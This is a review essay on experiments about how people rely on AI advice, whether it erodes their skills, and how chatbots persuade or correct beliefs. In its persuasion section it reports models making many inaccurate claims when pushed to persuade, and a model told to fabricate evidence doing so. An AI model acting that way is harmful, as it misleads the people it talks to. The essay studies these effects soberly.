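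*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer review, reports a similar result. It describes a system in which AI agents find new experiments, read them and add their results to a running average, with little human involvement. On average, human-AI combinations scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the human or the AI alone (interval 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps the earlier review's, so the results don't show that people have become worse at using AI. Stronger models would lower the average even if people's habits stayed the same, because the AI would more often outperform the human, and those are the cases where combinations do worse than the better of the two.

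In most of the experiments, people may also have had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines 74 studies from the earlier review and finds that most lacked design features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone when participants got both this feedback and the AI's explanations, but tended to do worse when they got explanations without feedback. Because the studies also differed in other ways, testing whether feedback caused the difference would require experiments that vary it directly.

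### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure this, researchers need to look separately at how people respond to right and wrong advice.

| | Person follows | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Uses good advice | Wastes good advice |
| AI wrong | Accepts an error | Catches an error |

One reason people accept errors is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking because a machine produced it. Not every accepted error comes from this bias. Someone whose AI adviser is right 95% of the time will sensibly follow it on many questions she can't check, and will sometimes be wrong as a result. To show that people accepted advice because it came from a machine, an experiment would need to give other people the same advice from a human.

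Average accuracy can rise while people catch fewer of the AI's errors. In an invented example with 100 yes-or-no decisions, a company replaces a weak AI system with a stronger one, and its employee comes to trust the AI more.

| | Weak AI, cautious employee | Strong AI, trusting employee |
|---|---|---|
| Uses good advice | 60 | 88 |
| Wastes good advice | 10 | 2 |
| Accepts an error | 15 | 9 |
| Catches an error | 15 | 1 |
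| **Correct decisions** | **75** | **89** |
| **Share of AI errors caught** | **50%** | **10%** |

Fewer errors get through with the strong system, so the company is better off. But the employee, who raised the weak AI's correct decisions from 70 to 75, now lowers the strong AI's from 90 to 89.

Her loss of vigilance matters most if the AI becomes less reliable without her noticing. Suppose the AI is right only half the time on an unfamiliar kind of case. She would make about 68 correct decisions in 100 if she were still as cautious about its advice as she used to be, but about 54 if she trusted it as she does now. Her score when the AI is performing normally would not show this difference.

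### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a calculator to do a sum, where the person still directs the reasoning.

In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

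Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. People opened the chat on a little over half of the questions.

| When people opened the chat | Gave the AI's answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| AI wrong | 79.8% | 20.2% |

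People without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to a chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were more confident than people without AI, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers.

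The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reported that people accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but that rate covers only the questions on which they chose to open the chat. Across all questions on which the AI was set to be wrong, people consulted it and gave its answer about 42% of the time.

Many of them would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot gave wrong answers that people find tempting. A rough calculation, which isn't in Shaw and Nave's paper, gives the share who would have been right without it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions. If it affected only the 52.8% on which people opened the chat, it lowered accuracy on those by about 27 points, which is serious but much smaller than 80%. So about a third of the time that people consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, they would have been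 right without it.

The experiment also shows how average accuracy can hide the problem. A chatbot that was right half the time still raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%. If people used chatbots the same way regardless of quality, any chatbot that was right more than 36% of the time would raise their average accuracy.

It is harder to say whether people had really surrendered, because Shaw and Nave observed their answers but not the thinking behind them. Some people may have reasoned about the puzzle and found the explanation convincing. People may also have had good experiences with ChatGPT and no reason to expect this version to be wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better judge can be sensible. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.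 This suggests that both trust and the ability to check the answer played a part.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer a hard question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that written sources rarely mention, so the AI's answers were almost always wrong.

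In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In two later experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, with a reminder before every question. The AI's answer appeared only on request in one of these experiments and automatically in the other.

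| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 11% |
| On request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 16% |
| Automatic, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 7% |
| Automatic, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 14% |

The low accuracy is to be expected, because the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. The more informative result is that having the AI's answer available almost stopped people from saying "I don't know", even when a wrong answer cost them money and they hadn't asked for help.

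With these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more than 50% likely to be right, and people with AI were that confident. In another of the experiments, when no money was at stake, average confidence was about 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. If we read the scale as a probability, the group without AI was quite well calibrated, since 28% of its answers were correct, but the group with AI was correct only 10% of the time. So people mostly decided whether to answer based on their confidence, and their mistake was to treat the AI's fluent answer as good evidence.

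The researchers used a fairly weak model, Step 3.5 Flash, and newer ones would have done less damage. They found that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got the same questions right, though all three failed on the hardest. The result therefore shows what people do when the AI is wrong, but doesn't measure how often it is wrong.

### Questioning an AI that is usually right

The participants in these experiments had little reason to suspect the AI. Recchia and colleagues wanted to know whether people can oversee AI systems that know more than they do. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, then asked them to question it. The researchers were worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who believes an AI is competent may read everything it says as support for its answer.

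The 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, which covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person first recorded her answer and how likely she thought it was to be right. She then talked to GPT-3.5 and could revise her answer. The model's own guess was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, so the advice helped. But they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's guess, and the difference was statistically significant.

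The two-by-two table shows that people gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's guess was wrong, or 38%. The overall accuracy implies that they agreed with the model in about 82% of the cases where it was right. Departing from the model's guesses therefore gained them 72 correct answers and lost them about 100, which explains the shortfall.

Even the 72 successes overstate how many errors people caught. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, people had exposed contradictions or worked out the answer by asking in different ways. The remaining 12 were mostly slips and guesses. People therefore caught about a fifth of the model's errors by questioning it.

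Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before their conversation. They moved less towards its guess, with an average shift that would take someone from 50% to about 75%, compared with 83% for the others. In an unplanned analysis, those who had read both sides did better when the model was wrong.

The arguments did not significantly improve final accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. The Brier scores of people who saw both sides were about 14% worse. A likely reason is that the arguments made people doubt the model on every question, including the three in four it answered correctly.

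In a second study, participants searched the web to check GPT-4's written answers, some with its guidance on what to look for. With or without that guidance, they became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. This suggests that telling people to check for themselves is not a reliable remedy, because they may find only what the AI has led them to expect.

Bowman and colleagues (2022) had earlier reported a more hopeful result, that people who asked a model questions did better than both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people did worse the longer they talked to the model. Many had probably succeeded by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This is a good strategy, but it helps less as models come to know nearly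 everything their users know.

### Changing how people get advice

These experiments also provide some evidence on four ways of helping people to use advice better.

| Change | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for both answers (Recchia) | More correct answers, but not in a planned test | Probably more doubt |
| Pay for accuracy and immediate feedback (Shaw and Nave) | Rejected advice 42% of the time, up from 20% | Followed advice 92% of the time, up from 88% |
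| Pay and penalties (Marcoccia) | Correct 16% of the time, up from 11% | Not tested |
| Showing advice only on request (Marcoccia) | Declined about as rarely as with automatic advice | Not tested |

Shaw and Nave's method is the most promising because it improved people's use of both good and bad advice. In their third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. The feedback could have taught them that the chatbot was often wrong, and the payment could have made them try harder, but the experiment can't separate these effects.

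However, people given pay and feedback also did much better on a puzzle they had to solve without AI, getting it right 64% of the time compared with 42% for the others. When the AI was set to be wrong, their accuracy fell to 45.5%, about 19 points lower than without AI, while people without pay or feedback lost about 12 points. Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles, but there is no sign that they reduced the damage done by bad advice. Many real decisions also lack immediate feedback.

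Asking people to record their own estimate first takes little time, and it should preserve information that they would lose by starting from the AI's answer. But everyone in Recchia and colleagues' first study did this, so the study can't show whether it helped. It wasn't enough on its own, since most people still ended up agreeing with the model when it was wrong. An organisation can also use a formula to combine the recorded estimate with the AI's, and later score both for accuracy.

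Other proposals are to delay the AI's answer or to state how uncertain it is, but none of these experiments tested either directly. Shaw and Nave's second experiment gives some reason to doubt that extra time is enough. People with unlimited time for each puzzle followed 75% of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 72% for people limited to 30 seconds. A forced pause might work differently if people had to use it to form their own view before seeing the AI's.

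An AI's stated confidence helps users only if it is lower when the AI is wrong. The models that Tiwari and colleagues studied failed a related test, because their stated confidence did not predict which questions they would forecast better than the market or crowd. Showing users this kind of confidence rating could make them trust wrong answers more.

Protective methods also take time and patience. Recchia and colleagues' participants spent about seven minutes on each question, far longer than many people would spend on a routine decision. None of these experiments was designed to measure how much users disliked the extra steps, but that dislike could determine whether people keep using a method outside a laboratory, where they can often switch it off or click through it.

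The other cost is good advice wasted. Suppose an AI is right with probability p on yes-or-no decisions, and a method raises the share of its errors that people catch by c percentage points while lowering the share of good advice they follow by l points. The method improves accuracy only if

(1 − p) × c > p × l.

If an AI is right 75% of the time, then to make better decisions overall, people must catch more than three extra percentage points of its errors for each extra percentage point of its good advice they reject. If it is right 95% of the time, they must catch more than 19. A method that only makes people more suspicious will therefore do more harm than good as AI improves, unless accepting an error is much worse than rejecting good advice. If it is ten times worse, the threshold of 19 falls to 1.9, so these methods make most sense for decisions where a single accepted error could be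 disastrous.

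## Studies of skill after reliance on AI

The experiments so far measured people's judgement while an AI was available, so they can't show whether relying on AI makes people worse at judging for themselves. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. Good assisted work can hide deskilling, so researchers have to test people without the AI.

The best way to measure deskilling is to give AI to some people chosen at random, let everyone work for a while, and then test both groups on the same problems without AI. Without random assignment, the people who use AI heavily may be those who were weaker or less interested to begin with.

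A test at the start helps to separate the two kinds of deskilling, failing to acquire a skill and losing one. Suppose two groups each solve 50% of the problems at first. A month later, the group that practised alone solves 70% and the group that practised with AI solves 55%. The AI group has learned less but hasn't lost anything. If it now solved only 45%, it would have lost some skill. Most of the trials involve people learning or practising something basic, so they mainly provide evidence about failure to acquire skills. The evidence about experts losing skills comes mostly from medicine.

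### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students. According to PsyPost, it took place in Turkey in autumn 2023 and covered about fifty classes, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with a plain chatbot that used GPT-4, and others with a guard-railed tutor that used the same model but gave hints and withheld the answers. A control group had neither. The students then took a test without AI.

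| Compared with the control group | Practice problems | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Guard-railed tutor | 127% better | About the same |

These are relative differences, so the harm from the plain chatbot equals a fall from 60 marks to about 50. Bastani and colleagues found that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice.

Practice results were a poor guide to how much students learned with either tool. Students who used the guard-railed tutor did best in practice, but KQED notes that they did no better on the test than those who had practised alone. The guardrails prevented most of the harm, but there is no sign that they produced extra learning. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

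### Learning to code

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar result for adults learning a professional skill. The researchers asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none had used. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI. Both researchers did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the result goes against the company's commercial interest.

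The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The AI group's largest shortfall was in debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). A likely reason is that this group had fewer errors to deal with. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical developer with AI ran into one.

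Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users' screens. The four people who left all the code to the AI finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as much as the control group. Two people had the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and because the developers chose their own way of working, the ones who asked good questions may already have been better programmers.

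In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite a clear warning. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check compliance. Researchers who run online trials can't be sure that they have an unaided group if they only ask people not to use AI.

### Giving up sooner

People may also do worse without AI because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three online experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions with GPT-5, which gave them the correct answer if they asked. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem and lost nothing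 by giving a wrong answer, so the researchers treated a skip as giving up.

| Unaided test | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment is unreliable. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions therefore removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group. If everyone excluded had failed the whole test, both groups would have scored about 55%.

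In the other two experiments, the researchers used an unaided test at the start to decide whom to exclude. In the fractions experiment, the gap fell to six percentage points but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not. In the reading experiment, both differences were significant.

Skipping can explain at most about half the gap in correct answers in each experiment, even if people would have solved every problem they skipped. The rest may be because people had practised less, or tried less hard on the problems they did answer. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so people may have seen little point in doing by hand what the AI had just done for them. They might have tried harder in an exam or at work.

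In the second experiment, people who said they had used the AI mainly for answers solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. This doesn't show that hints are safe, because the people who asked for them may have been more able or more motivated to begin with. That was probably true of the people who had the AI and ignored it, who solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although both groups had practised without help. The short initial test may not have picked up these differences.

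Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after a 10 to 15 minute session, so they can't say whether the effect lasts or grows. They cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates still did worse some time after AI-assisted coursework. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million exercises on a tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions testing what they remembered. The data come from ordinary use of the system, but nobody assigned the students to use AI, and other things about their schooling changed over those years.

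### Brain recordings

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, looked for signs of lasting harm in the brain. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people who wrote essays with a language model, a search engine or neither. The language-model group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the scalp are related. Its members also struggled to quote from their own essays. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the groups switched. Those who had used the language model and now wrote unaided still had reduced connectivity.

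In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that the original study's design needed about 159 participants. They also object that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without clearly explaining how they corrected for running so many. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* gives opposite accounts of one result from the fourth session in different places. Participants also wrote on familiar topics in that session, which could have changed their brain activity regardless of which tool they had used before. Participants who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who used no tool, although Kosmyna and colleagues argue that the harm increases with the amount of outside help.

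Even with a larger sample, the recordings would provide little evidence about deskilling. People remember less of a text they didn't write, and weaker connectivity doesn't establish that they have become worse writers. To test for deskilling, researchers would need to compare unaided essays from all the groups, written under the same conditions and marked by people who don't know who wrote them.

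### Experienced doctors

Colonoscopy provides better evidence about experts because clinics record how often doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

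The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. A fall of this size could matter to patients, because missed adenomas can develop into cancer.

It is less clear that AI caused the fall. The Hospitalist reports that, after AI was introduced, the centres decided at random which examinations would use it. The later examinations with and without AI were therefore comparable with each other, but not with the earlier ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that longer-term trends, a different mix of patients or the time of year could also explain the change. Workload might also have contributed. If about half of the later examinations used AI, the centres carried out around 1,300 in three months, compared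 with 795 before.

Detection rates fell more at centres that had started with higher ones. Budzyń and colleagues took this as a sign that AI can affect even highly skilled doctors. But a centre with an unusually high rate in one period will tend to have a lower one in the next by chance alone.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

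| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors also did not find more polyps while the AI was on, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit from the AI, but they had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

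The Polish doctors were also tested while they were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors were tested after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after people stop using AI. They cite research in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on. The Polish doctors may therefore have picked up a habit of searching less actively, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then tested them all without it, would provide much stronger evidence than either study.

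### How forecasters learn

No published study appears to have measured whether forecasters lose skill when they rely on AI. The best available guide is what we know about how people become good at forecasting and which parts of that process AI would replace.

The Good Judgment Project tested forecasting training by randomly assigning some volunteers to receive it. The training taught them to start with a base rate (how often similar events have happened before), average different estimates and watch for common biases. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that the training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of the tournament. People who practised more were also more accurate, but the amount of practice was not randomly assigned, so part of that difference may exist because keener people practised more.

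| Step in making a forecast | What the forecaster practises | What happens if she passes on an AI's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Find similar past events | Choosing a sensible base rate | The AI chooses, and she may not see the alternatives |
| Read the evidence | Judging what matters and what is stale | She reads a summary at most |
| State a probability | Turning a vague belief into a number | She copies the number |
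| Revise it | Deciding how far news should move her | The AI revises it |
| Receive a score | Learning how her own judgement goes wrong | The score measures the AI's judgement |

A forecaster who hands a question to an AI can easily overlook the loss of feedback, because she still receives a score. She can't tell from that score, however good, whether she tends to be overconfident. Forecasters also get feedback slowly. The participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments saw the correct solution as soon as they got a problem wrong, whereas a forecaster may wait months for an outcome. She has fewer chances to learn from her mistakes, so she may lose more by handing over each question.

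The coding and mathematics trials make it plausible that newcomers will learn less about forecasting if an AI does it for them. The trials provide much less evidence about existing superforecasters, who might keep their skills for years or fairly quickly lose the habit of looking for base rates.

A trial could test whether reliance on AI erodes forecasting skill, but it would have to be larger than Shen and Tamkin's. Suppose that reliance worsens forecasters' Brier scores by about as much as training improves them, which is 0.02 on an average of 0.20, and that individual forecasters' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. Researchers would then need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. They would also need enough questions answered without AI at the end to score each person reliably, which would take months unless the questions resolved quickly.

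### Skills worth keeping

People have let machines take over many skills, such as working out square roots, without much harm. This is fairly safe if the machine is reliable and always available, and if no other skill depends on the lost one. Children need fractions to learn algebra, as Liu and colleagues point out, but an adult who already knows algebra can leave the arithmetic to a calculator. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to have less need to remember the exact syntax of a command.

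AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received ChatGPT's written help with mathematics problems had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. This is compatible with Bastani and colleagues' result, because people without help learned almost nothing, so the AI had little useful practice to replace. Someone who is stuck may learn more from an explanation than from struggling alone, but an explanation takes practice away from someone who could have found the answer.

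The design of the tool therefore matters. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* similarly concludes that AI mentoring can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if it is barred from giving answers and concentrates on strategy and reflection. A forecasting tutor could ask a learner for base rates and probabilities on past events she doesn't know about, and score her at once. She would get in an afternoon the feedback that a tournament spreads over a year, although nobody seems to have tested whether this produces better forecasters. A learner who wants the answer can usually get around such guardrails by opening an ordinary chatbot in another window, and Liu and colleagues doubt that these measures will do more than help at the margins.

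People who hand work to an AI still need enough skill to notice its mistakes. Shen and Tamkin list debugging, reading code and understanding the underlying concepts as the skills needed to supervise AI-written code. In their trial, the AI group fell furthest behind in debugging, so its members would have been least prepared to catch an AI's mistakes.

Checking a forecast probably takes less skill than making one. A person can leave the news search and the arithmetic to the AI, but she should be able to tell whether it has picked suitable past events for its base rate, answered the exact question, and used up-to-date evidence. Researchers could test this ability by planting errors of these kinds in AI forecasts and comparing how many of them people catch after practising with AI and after practising without it.

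An organisation can also check an AI forecaster by scoring its past forecasts, which takes no forecasting skill. This works well for questions like those already scored, but much less well for an unfamiliar crisis or an event twenty years away, where someone has to judge the AI's reasoning directly. An organisation that expects to face such questions has a reason to keep some people forecasting without AI, even if their everyday forecasts are less accurate than the AI's.

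## Experiments on AI persuasion, flattery and the correction of false beliefs

In the studies so far, people used AI to help with a task. A campaign can also use AI to change people's minds, and a chatbot can strengthen a mistaken belief just by agreeing with it. To measure these effects, researchers ask people to rate how strongly they hold a belief, usually from 0 to 100, then randomly assign them to different conversations and ask again. A control group often talks with an AI about an unrelated topic, which shows how much people's answers would have changed anyway. Some researchers ask again weeks or months later to see how much of the change has lasted.

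A chatbot can change people's beliefs without making them more accurate. If it moves people ten points towards supporting a new tax, there is no outcome to score them against. Confidence in a factual claim can be scored. Someone who is 80% confident in a false claim has a Brier score of 0.64, and if a conversation lowers her confidence to 60%, her score improves to 0.36. But a chatbot that made people doubt everything would also improve their scores on false claims, so a complete test has to include true ones.

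### What makes an AI persuasive

The largest of these studies is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. In a typical version of the experiment, people agreed with the model's position about 9 points more than the control group did. This is a shift in the average answer, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

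The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive. They also used an AI system with web search to check the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher, among models with the same later training |
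| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | 12.5 points lower |
| Open-weight models: picking the reply that another model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | 2.2 points lower |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | +2.3 | 10 to 16 points lower in the most persuasive models |

Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people have worried about, added only 0.4 points. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than telling it to be persuasive. The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, since each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

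Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But when Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, compared with 6 in a typical conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16%. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A plausible explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of well-supported ones. If so, a developer could insist on accuracy without losing much persuasive power, at least on political questions where both sides have true things to say.

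### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released in June 2026) compared leading AI models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who are good at persuasion. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The debaters, who chose the questions, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition.

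| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

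The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the restriction, the number of claims it made also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12. This suggests that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can say, but the experiment can't separate the effects of speed, length and number of claims because the restriction changed all three.

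The rules also put the human persuaders at some disadvantage by barring them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, both of which a real campaigner could do. Canvassers also usually work face to face or by telephone, which nobody tested here.

In a separate experiment, the AI and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with an irrelevant conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 15-pence gap between the AI and the canvassers is well established (95% confidence interval 11 to 18).

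Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

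### The effect of paid attention

The participants in these experiments were paid, and they agreed to a conversation before they knew its topic. Most political messages reach people who are doing something else and can ignore them. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have been interested. This doesn't show how many people would start such a conversation unpaid.

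A chatbot's effect on public opinion depends heavily on how many people talk to it for as long as the participants did. Suppose a campaign's chatbot contacts a million voters, and 1% of them talk to it for that long. If those 10,000 people move by 13 points, average opinion among the million moves by 0.13 points, and the shift shrinks to about 0.02 points after ten months. The campaign might do better by reaching twice as many people than by using a more persuasive model.

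Someone who uses a chatbot every day for work gives it far more attention than she would give a campaign, and its maker could influence her over many small conversations. The experiments mostly measure the effect of one conversation, so they can't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same kind of conversation can correct a false belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds. It discussed an unrelated topic with the control group. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversation took about eight minutes.

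Belief in the theory fell by about 20%. In the original figures, the fall was 16.8 points larger than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points larger in the second. Participants in the first experiment had not significantly returned towards their old beliefs after ten days or two months. The effect was far more durable than that of political persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, where between 36% and 42% remained after one month. One possible reason is that people keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration, whereas few hear new arguments that the moon landing was faked.

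The journal *Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had reported inconsistencies in how they applied their rules for excluding participants. They said a reanalysis upheld the findings, Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The correction they added to their public archive in September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, includes 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the original 2,190. The reduction is still about 20% and lasts two months.

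New experiments by the same researchers are better evidence that the effect is real. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation with GPT-5.2 and by 1.4 points in the control group. The average participant went from about 81 to 66 out of 100, and so was still fairly confident in the theory. As probabilities of a false claim, these ratings would have Brier scores of 0.65 before the conversation and 0.43 after it, both worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Of those who initially leaned towards the theory, 23% ended up leaning against it.

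The researchers also changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which ones mattered.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
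| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

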